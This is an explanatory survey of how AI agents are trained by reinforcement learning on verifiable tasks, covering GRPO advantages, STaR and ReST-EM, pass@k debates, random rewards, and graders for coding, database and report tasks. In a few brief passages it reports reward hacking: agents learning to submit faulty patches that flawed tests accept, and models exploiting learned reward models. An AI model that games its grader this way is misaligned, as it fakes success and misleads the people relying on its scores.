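# Training long-horizon AI agents on checkable tasks and on tasks they write and judge themselves

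## How an agent is trained by trial and error

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It sends a command to a piece of software, reads the result and chooses its next command, until it submits its work or runs out of time. AI companies and academic groups now train these agents largely by trial and error, a form of reinforcement learning, on tasks whose outcome a program can check. Someone has to write the tasks, score the attempts and decide which attempts should change the model. At first, people did almost all of this themselves or wrote programs to do it. Since 2025, researchers have been handing this work to models.

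### Agents, environments and tasks

In most early reinforcement learning on language models, the model received a prompt, wrote one response and got a score, and the episode ended. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the agent's situation, in which an action can change the environment, the next action depends on the result, and the model sees only part of the environment.

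The function kernS in sympy, a Python library for algebra, crashed when a user gave it the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The report of that crash is now a task in SWE-bench, a collection of tasks that researchers made from resolved issue reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the report and a copy of the sympy code from before the repair, and has to edit the code to fix the bug. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that two groups of tests, which the agent doesn't see, then check the edited code. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is properly fixed. For this bug, the test checks that kernS returns 2*x/(x-1) for the expression that used to crash it. The pass-to-pass tests already passed on the old code and must still pass after the edit, which guards against a repair that breaks something else.

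The environment consists of the sandboxed copy of the repository, the operating system and tools around it, the actions it allows, and the state those actions change. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on tasks of this kind. Their environment allowed shell commands, a file-editing command, a few search utilities, and a submit command that ended the attempt. Its state was everything in the sandbox, including running processes. The model had no direct access to this state. It received the output of its commands and chose each new command based on all the earlier commands and outputs.

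A task consists of an instruction, a starting state and a grader, which turns an attempt into a score. Here the grader is the program that runs the tests, but it can also be another model. An attempt is one complete run, from reading the report to submitting a repair, which programmers call a patch. Anthropic calls an attempt a trial, while research papers call it a rollout, a trajectory or an episode. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, found that practitioners also distinguish environments from tasks in different ways.

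The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote, in a post excerpted by Willison (2025), that an environment where a model practises has to be resettable, practical to run many times, and able to produce a score. A code repository resets easily and often comes with tests, but it is less practical to run repeatedly. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, each attempt at a coding task took tens to hundreds of tool calls, and scoring it meant starting a sandbox and running a test suite.

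### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights to make behaviour that led to high scores more probable and behaviour that led to low scores less probable. A language model writes text in small units called tokens, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of everything it wrote during an attempt, which training raises or lowers.

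Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes the procedure as a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each of several questions and updating the model to make the correct answers more likely. When the score comes from an objective check, such as a test suite, rather than a model of human preferences, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Lambert and his co-authors coined.

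A bare score does not settle how hard to push. Success on a task that the model nearly always solves carries little information, and success on one that it nearly always fails carries a lot. So the algorithm needs a baseline, meaning the score one would have expected. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets its baseline from a second neural network, typically of a size comparable to the model in training, which learns to predict scores. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed something much cheaper. Its algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times and takes the group's own average as the baseline. For each attempt it then computes an "advantage":

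advantage = (score of this attempt − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Suppose the agent attempts the kernS task eight times and two of the eight patches pass all the tests. The scores are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero: two strong pushes upward balance six weaker pushes downward. Every token in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. (The full algorithm also limits how far a single update can move the model.) Other splits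 of eight attempts work out like this:

| Successes out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none to score |

In the first and last rows, all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed. Every score then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model does not change, however much compute the attempts used. (Programmers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Groups with identical scores are common on hard tasks, and many training recipes discard them. *Rufus-Air* goes further and removes beforehand the tasks that the model solves reliably or never solves.

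Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved an exact version of this point. With pass-or-fail scores, the update from one task is the average direction of the successes minus that of the failures, multiplied by the group's standard deviation. An even split therefore gives the strongest update, other things being equal. Researchers still disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation when computing advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step, which makes the update proportional to the square of the standard deviation. In the kernS example, the advantages would become +0.75 and −0.25. A task that the model solves once in eight tries changes the model about two-thirds as much as an evenly split task with the division, and less than half as much without it. Dividing therefore shifts training towards very easy and very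 hard tasks, and whether that is desirable depends on how much one trusts the rare successes there.

### Scoring the outcome or the steps

The kernS grader gives one score, at the end. This is an outcome reward, and it doesn't show which of the agent's commands deserved credit. If an agent finds the faulty line at once but botches the edit, GRPO will make both the good search and the bad edit less likely. A step reward (also called a process reward) scores intermediate steps as well. *DeepSeekMath* describes both versions. In the step version, a separate model scores each step of a solution, and the algorithm normalises those scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward, so early steps get credit for what they lead to. The drawback is that this requires an extra trained model, which can misjudge what counts as a good step.

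Coding agents often do without one. In *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for software agents, the basic reward is 1 if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes and 0 otherwise. Lambert mentions set-ups that give partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an agent that gets most of the way receives the same reward as one that does nothing. *SWE-Master* traced a collapse in training to this problem and stabilised training partly by submitting the agent's unfinished work for testing when its budget ran out.

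### Fine-tuning on successful attempts

A simpler alternative to reinforcement learning is to run the model on many tasks, keep only the attempts that pass, and train the model to imitate them. In the kernS example, this means keeping two attempts and discarding six, so the model is not trained to avoid its failures. Barber and Denain report that some developers like the method anyway because it needs only one good attempt at a task, while reinforcement learning needs several that differ in score.

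Golubev and colleagues used the two methods one after the other. They began with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model (anyone can download it). It solved 11% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human developers had screened for fairness. They ran the model ten times on each of their training tasks and kept the 6,548 attempts that passed. One round of fine-tuning on these attempts raised its score to 20%. Reinforcement learning, with groups of ten attempts, then raised it to 39%.

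The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of reinforcement learning, because it came second and ran for many rounds, with longer attempts allowed in the later ones. Part of the first gain also came from correcting the format of the model's commands, which had been its main weakness. Trial and error can only reinforce successes that sometimes occur, but even before training the model solved 31% of the benchmark's tasks at least once in ten tries. Smaller models have since improved through reinforcement learning alone. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B rose from 41.8% to 56.4% on the same benchmark, with about 6,000 training examples.

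Results also depend on which version of the model wrote the attempts it imitates. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct answers the model generated during training. The two did about equally well early on, but later the newer answers gave clearly better results, presumably because the model had by then changed substantially from its initial version.

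### Why checking is often easier than solving

This training depends on a grader that can recognise successes the model cannot reliably produce. That is possible because solving a task usually involves search, while checking an answer does not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a checker can, in principle, also solve the task by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes. The difference is how much searching this takes. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives the example of a sudoku, which is slow to fill in but trivial to check. Wei adds that doing some work in advance can widen the gap. For example, reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but good tests, once written, can quickly check any number of attempts.

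Models show the same gap when they check their own work, at least in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models grade each step of their own solutions to very hard problems, and compared their grades with those of human annotators. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a low standard, since a model that approved every step would exactly match the share it had written correctly.

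Checking an answer can also take as much work as producing it, or more. In another of Wei's examples, checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives one general reason. When a question has many right answers, a solver needs to find only one, while a checker must tell right from wrong in all the borderline cases.

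Software tests fall somewhere in between, since they reject some correct patches and accept some wrong ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One test imported a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that used any other name failed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11% of the patches that pass are incorrect. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass, although the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback,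 as a human developer would.

During training, such errors directly affect the advantages. In a group with two passes out of eight, a sound patch that a bad test rejects gets −0.58, and a faulty patch that the test accepts gets +1.73. An agent rewarded for enough faulty patches can learn to produce them on purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

### Four jobs in the training loop

Any loop of this kind involves four jobs: writing tasks, attempting them, grading the attempts, and choosing what the model trains on. In the work of Golubev and colleagues, software developers had in effect written the tasks already, by reporting bugs and writing the tests that came with the repairs. The model attempted the tasks, and its attempts were graded by running those tests. The researchers did most of the choosing. They cut a pool of 21,336 tasks to 7,249, for example by removing tasks whose tests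 gave different results on repeated runs, and later dropped those that the model solved about two-thirds of the time or had never solved. A language model played a small part in the selection, because the researchers used its ratings to remove unclear bug reports.

Human labour makes the first job expensive. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) used 1,700 tasks, all made by experts. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, the third job is the tighter limit, because on long pieces of work it is often harder to verify what an agent did than to get it to do something. Researchers have responded to both problems by giving these jobs to models one by one, as the history below describes.

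## Checked answers become a training signal (2022 to January 2025)

In a board game, one program can do all four jobs of the training loop. AlphaZero, built by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead and pick the moves for both sides. When the game ends, the rules determine the score, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then brings the network's forecasts closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices, and the updated network plays the next games. AlphaZero began with random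 moves and within 24 hours played all three games at a superhuman level. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program.

In games, the rules determined who won, and a program that played both sides always had an opponent exactly as strong as itself. Algebra problems and bug reports come with neither advantage, so someone has to write each problem and know the answer. The first language models that learned from their own work took both the problems and the answers from collections that people had already made.

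### STaR and ReST-EM

Language models answer hard questions better when they first write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. But most question sets contain only answers, and paying people to write reasoning for thousands of questions is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model write it instead. Their procedure, the Self-Taught Reasoner, runs as follows:

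1. Show the model about ten worked examples with the reasoning written out, and have it answer every training question in the same style.
2. Compare each final answer with the answer key and discard the attempts that got it wrong.
3. For each question the model got wrong, give it the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads there. If the reasoning does arrive at that answer, keep it and delete the hint, as though the model had needed no help.
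4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on everything kept.
5. Start again with the new model, and stop when scores level off.

Step 3 includes hints because the model otherwise learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong, and training stalls once it stops solving new ones.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples alone and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. STaR raised its score to 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them, about the same as a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. On grade-school word problems, its score rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%. In a third experiment, on addition without hints, the model generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it could add numbers one digit shorter. The loop works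 only if the model can already solve some of the problems. GPT-2, which is older and smaller, solved too few for the loop to start, even on addition.

STaR already turns completed tasks into training data for the next version of a model, keeping solutions whose final answers match a human answer key. Because only the final answer is checked, a blind guess on a five-choice question passes one time in five, whatever reasoning comes before it. Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the kept solutions merely restated the question, asserting that the answer must have some property and that the chosen option has it. When they sampled solutions more randomly, the model reached more right answers by accident. On addition, its written working then drifted into nonsense, and the model stopped improving. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that training this way also often makes a model's confidence a worse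 guide to whether it is right.

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, simplified the loop and tried it on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. Their method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, or 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming problems. It checks the mathematics solutions against an answer key and the programs against test cases. It keeps at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the training data, then fine-tunes the original model on them and repeats the process. It leaves out STaR's hints, which in early trials had produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

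The "EM" stands for expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps, and it gives an exact description of what one round aims at. Write p(y) for the probability that the current model produces solution y to some problem, and r(y) for the grade, 1 or 0. The target for the next model is

q(y) = r(y) × p(y) ÷ s

where s is the solve rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose a model finds one correct solution in 20% of attempts, a different correct one in 5%, and fails otherwise. Then s is 0.25, and the target gives the two solutions 80% and 20%. The wrong answers have gone, but the first solution is still four times as likely as the second, and a solution that had no chance before has none now. On a single problem, then, the method only redistributes probability. Anything more has to come from what fine-tuning on one problem does to the model's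 behaviour on others.

The gains levelled off quickly. On the mathematics problems, the larger model scored 41% after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped a little. On the programming problems, the second round lowered test scores while training scores kept rising, probably because the model was overfitting the small problem set. Singh and colleagues also compared training on human-written solutions with training on the model's own, using one solution to each of about 5,000 problems. The model's solutions worked better, perhaps because they were closer to what it would have written anyway. People still had to provide the problems and the grader, and Singh and colleagues suggested automating both, probably with language models.

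### From filtering to reinforcement learning

STaR is a rough form of reinforcement learning in which failures have no effect on the model. Full reinforcement learning also uses the failures, and it keeps sampling new attempts from the latest version of the model throughout training. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes a long internal chain of thought before it responds. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use that chain of thought productively. The company reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and would place among the top 500 US students on AIME, a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. OpenAI did not publish the training recipe.

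Two months later, *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gave a complete recipe and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The training questions were school and competition mathematics problems, plus instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. Reinforcement learning was the last of several training stages, and its effects were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school mathematics and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems, while its average over all benchmarks rose by 0.4 points. Adding scores from a reward model, a neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer, made the results worse.

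*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported much larger effects. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Two fixed rules with equal weight set the reward. One checked the answer, against the known result for mathematics or with test cases for code. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. Over training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew longer, and it began to re-examine its own reasoning, often after writing "wait".

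DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, in its experience, models learned to exploit them during large-scale training. Reward models also need retraining as the main model changes, which takes compute and complicates training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added fine-tuning on readable examples and further rounds of reinforcement learning. These rounds used reward models to judge helpfulness and safety, but DeepSeek included preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps because using them for longer led to reward hacking. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and reached the 96th percentile on the programming site Codeforces. It scored 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, not a large improvement over DeepSeek's previous model.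 The company had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate.

All this work has the same weakness as STaR's filter. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee that a model's written reasoning influences its answer, or that a second model reading only the reasoning would reach the same answer.

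### Pass@k and the limits of the base model

DeepSeek said that its base model could already produce plausible solutions and that reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. This raises the question of whether such training adds ability or only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. Researchers call the second possibility sharpening, and a training loop that does only this will run out of things to learn.

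Most of the evidence uses a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks. Pass@1 is the ordinary score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the usual way to estimate it. Make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the successes c, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. In the kernS example, two of eight attempts passed, and 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79. Plugging the observed rate of 25% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 0.68, and on average that shortcut comes out too low.

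Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. For example, a base model might solve problem A in half its attempts and problem B in 2%. If training lifts A to 95% and drops B to zero, pass@1 averaged over the two rises from 26% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. GRPO does little to prevent the drop on B. With groups of eight attempts, about 85% of the groups on B contain no success and so produce no update, while training on other problems keeps changing the model.

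In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the base models caught up by the time k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model given 128 attempts solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, instead raised pass@k at every k.

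With so many attempts, the base model could reach some correct answers by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. In the school-level set, the base model had at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of the 25 problems it rarely solved. Guessing also cannot explain the programming results, since a random program will not pass a set of tests. The evidence that trained models use only reasoning the base model could already produce is weaker. It rests partly on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, which was compared on two problems.

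Pass@k also has limits as a measure of what a model can do. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, so "cannot solve" always means "solves too rarely to see". A base model's wide coverage is useful only if a reliable checker can pick out one correct answer among a thousand wrong ones, and pass@1 matters more for a user who gets one answer. The crossing is also not universal, since Singh and colleagues had found that ReST-EM improved pass@k at every k they tried.

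### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) challenged the sharpening view in *ProRL*. They trained for much longer than usual and reported reasoning strategies that the base model could not reach even with extensive sampling. A result like this can refute the claim that training never goes beyond what sampling the base model would find, though it can't show that the base model's chance of success was exactly zero. NVIDIA, where the work was done, later extended it in a second version, which combined longer schedules, a broad range of subjects and stronger limits on the model's drift.

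The distinction between sharpening old abilities and creating new ones may matter less than it seems, because on long tasks it depends partly on whether one counts steps or finished solutions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks lets a model assemble long chains of reasoning that were absent before. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If a problem takes 40 independent steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1.6 million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. Each step has only become more reliable, which looks like sharpening, yet the base model would not have solved the problem in any practical number of attempts.

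### Random rewards

A rise in score does not even prove that the model learned from the grader. The *Spurious Rewards* experiments of 2025 gave rewards at random instead of using a grader. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct ones. The effect largely vanished on the 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

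Random rewards should cancel out over many attempts. One proposed explanation for why they don't is clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 85% can fall no lower than 68%, but its upper limit would be 102%, which it can never reach. Training can therefore raise the probability of likely tokens more freely than lower it, which strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. This Qwen model already tends to work through mathematics by writing code, which helps.

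A second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers calculate that the clipping effect is too small to provide a training signal, and they report gains in models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains more to how strong the model already was.

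*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence that the prompt matters. When researchers rewarded models at random on strings of meaningless tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. Two versions of a model also responded differently to identical attempts and random rewards. Apparently, a prompt can bring out a useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce. Correct rewards still did better wherever the comparison was clean. But a study that reports gains only on one model family and an old benchmark, without a random-reward control, is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

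### Where the gains come from

The most informative test from 2026 examines where a trained model's improvement comes from. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by GRPO, on 120 AIME problems. They first sharpened the base model without training it, using a sampling method that makes its likely answers much more likely. (Researchers have proved that rewards a model derives from its own judgements also have a sharpening effect.) The sampling method raised scores by 2 to 4 points on the easier MATH-500 but gave no consistent gain on AIME.

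Then they let the base model write, and stepped in only where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, at about 4% of positions. Using the trained model's choice at those points recovered nearly all of the improvement:

| How the answer is written | Score on one attempt | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
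| Same opening, with the base model's own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's top choice at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

More than a third of the gain came from one opening word that the trained model habitually used. The larger part came from later choices that the base model's own preferences did not reproduce. The borrowed tokens were few, but each changed all the text that followed, and responses became nearly twice as long. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, so accuracy can improve with less loss of variety than GRPO training usually causes.

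For models of this size on competition mathematics, the evidence suggests that the base model can write almost all of a good solution, and that training teaches it a small number of choices it would otherwise seldom make in the right places. Training therefore seems to do more than strengthen the model's existing preferences, but much less than teach it a new set of skills.

These experiments all concern single written answers. Yue and colleagues suggested that models might need to interact with an environment over many turns to gain really new experience. The software agent of Golubev and colleagues provides weak evidence for this. After training, it solved more of its benchmark with one attempt per task than the original model had with ten. But the original model might have solved as many with a few hundred attempts.

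## Tasks move into working environments (from late 2024)

An answer key is enough to train a model on equations, but little paid work, whether changing a customer's order or preparing a spreadsheet, ends in an answer that someone could have written down beforehand. To train agents on jobs like these, developers need a copy of the software people use and a program that can inspect the result. Barber and Denain describe how AI companies widened their training tasks after o1, which had learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. By early 2026, when Barber and Denain published their interviews, office work such as filing expense reports and updating customer records had become a major area of growth.

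The learning algorithm did not have to change, because GRPO needs only a score for each attempt, whether the attempt is a page of algebra or a series of sixty commands. The difficulty is producing a meaningful score.

### Building a task from a repository

Programmers had already written most of what coding tasks need. To turn a bug like the one in kernS into a task, a builder looks for a repair that was submitted with new tests, restores the code from just before the repair, and runs the tests on both versions to sort them into the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass groups. The builder packs the old code, with an operating system and the right versions of its libraries, into a container, a sealed package that runs the same way on any machine. The builder also removes the project's later history, because an agent could look up the repair there.

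A coding environment usually supports only one task, because each bug is tied to one snapshot of the code, whereas a working copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds. Some developers now add other tools that programmers use at work to coding environments, such as an issue tracker and an editor.

### Grading what the agent leaves behind

A refund or a hotel booking leaves no code to test. It leaves changed records, so the grader compares records. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, define the comparison exactly. Write s_final for the database when the agent stops, and s_target for the database as it should look once the job is done. Then

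DIFF(s_final, s_target) = the number of rows that appear in one version but not in the other, added up over all tables

and the agent succeeds only if DIFF is zero. Suppose a customer returns a keyboard. In the target, the order reads "returned" and the stock table shows 12 keyboards. An agent that updates the order but forgets the stock leaves a row with 11 keyboards where the target has a row with 12. Each version now has one row that the other lacks, so DIFF is 2 and the attempt fails. It would also fail if the agent did everything right and then cancelled somebody else's order. The comparison skips row numbers and timestamps, which can differ between equally good attempts.

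The agent may take any route to the target, including one with mistakes that it later corrects. Many older tool-use tests instead checked whether the model had written one particular command. The drawback of allowing any route is that the task needs a single right end state. If the instruction doesn't rule out replacements, an agent can fail for arranging one that would have made the customer just as happy.

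### A grader with 23 criteria

Reports and slide decks have no single right end state, so graders check them against a list of criteria. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) gives a full example. The agent plays an analyst at an investment firm whose committee wants to know whether some well-known patterns in share prices still earn extra returns, and in which parts of the world. The agent gets a folder of 297 data files and must produce a slide deck, a workbook and a cleaned data file. The folder contains traps, such as files that stack monthly and yearly figures in one table and files that mark missing values with −99.99.

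A program checks eight of the 23 criteria, and a language model judges the other 15. They include these:

| Criterion | Who checks it |
|---|---|
| The workbook opens and has at least one filled sheet | Program |
| The report gives the right start date for the emerging-market data, which differs from that of the developed markets | Program |
| The analysis compares regions over a period that all of them cover | Model |
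| Monthly statistics leave out the yearly figures | Model |
| The analysis treats −99.99 and −999 as missing values | Model |
| The report discusses the different data providers behind the regional figures | Model |

The program's score is the share of its criteria that the attempt passes. The judge gives each of its own criteria 0 to 10 points, and its score is the average divided by ten. An attempt that passes six of the program's eight criteria and averages 7 points from the judge gets scores of 0.75 and 0.70.

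Criteria like these can be wrong. Before writing any, the system that built this task had a model inspect the files and record facts about them, with the calculation behind each one. This caught one mistaken assumption, that all the international data began in July 1990. The emerging-market series begins a year earlier.

Combining the two scores also seems to yield better training data. In one experiment, the researchers built three sets of 1,000 attempts, one selected by the program's score, one by the judge's score and one by the average of the two, all with a threshold of 0.7. A model fine-tuned on the set selected by average scored 22.1 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional problems. The models trained on the other two sets scored 14.9 and 15.6.

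### What makes a task usable

The people Barber and Denain interviewed agreed most that a high score has to mean the agent did the job. Agents find ways around graders, and building a grader that withstands them usually takes many rounds of repair. NVIDIA advises developers to run a new grader on 50 to 100 outputs before any training and compare its scores with their own judgement.

A low score also has to reflect the quality of the model's work. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a project that trained a model to paint with code. The scoring software sometimes timed out and returned a zero, so a computer fault was treated as a bad painting in training. The developer fixed this by leaving the affected attempts out of their groups.

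The task must also be possible to complete. If a model never solves it, the problem may be hard, the website may be broken, or the instructions may omit something essential. One founder of an environment company accepted tasks with a solve rate of zero only if a second expert had completed them without seeing the answer.

Finally, the solve rate has to lie somewhere between never and always, since a group of identical scores teaches the model nothing. For a task with solve rate s and a group of n attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

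1 − sⁿ − (1 − s)ⁿ

Several interviewees wanted a solve rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. With groups of 16 attempts, a common size, a task solved 2% of the time gives a usable group, one with both successes and failures, only 28% of the time, so almost three-quarters of the compute spent on it is wasted. One interviewee would drop a task once the model solved about 70% of attempts. At that rate 99.7% of groups are still usable, so the reason is presumably that the compute is more useful on harder tasks.

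Small changes in wording can make a task much harder. The data company Turing built a set of calendar tasks and found that agents completed about 90% of them when the instruction named the exact calendar, but about 40% when it described the calendar in ordinary language.

### What tasks and environments cost

Barber and Denain collected these prices in early 2026:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
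| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract with an AI company, per quarter | often six or seven figures |
| Sole use of a task or environment | 4 to 5 times the shared price |

The start-up Mechanize estimated that an AI company spends about $2,400 on computing for each task it trains on. Most tasks cost less than that, so buying cheap, faulty ones is a poor way to save money. Total spending on environments was still small compared with spending on computing. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

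Most buyers use the tasks for reinforcement learning. One supplier received perhaps 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks. Companies also use the tasks for fine-tuning on successful attempts, and a founder said that developers behind the leaders prefer this because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. Suppliers could easily find experts to write tasks but had more trouble managing them, including making sure that they didn't secretly use a language model to write the tasks.

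### Websites rebuilt by a coding agent

Other researchers hand the building to models openly. A live website is a poor place to train, because an agent can disturb other users, many sites block automated visitors, and nobody outside the company can reset the site or look into its database. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, therefore have a coding agent build an imitation. Their system works as follows:

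1. The coding agent, which runs on GPT-5.2, receives screenshots of a real site and writes a working copy, with its own database and a script that resets it.
2. It opens the copy in a browser, tries the functions and repairs whatever fails.
3. It writes a set of commands through which a program can query the database directly. The web agent in training has no access to these.
4. A language model writes about 50 tasks for the site, each with a short program that works out the answer. One task asks for the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio, and its monthly rent. The program searches the database for Columbus, sorts by price and returns the first entry.
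5. Running this program shows whether the task is possible, and its output becomes the answer that the grader expects.
6. The web agent attempts the tasks by clicking and typing, and the researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that pass.

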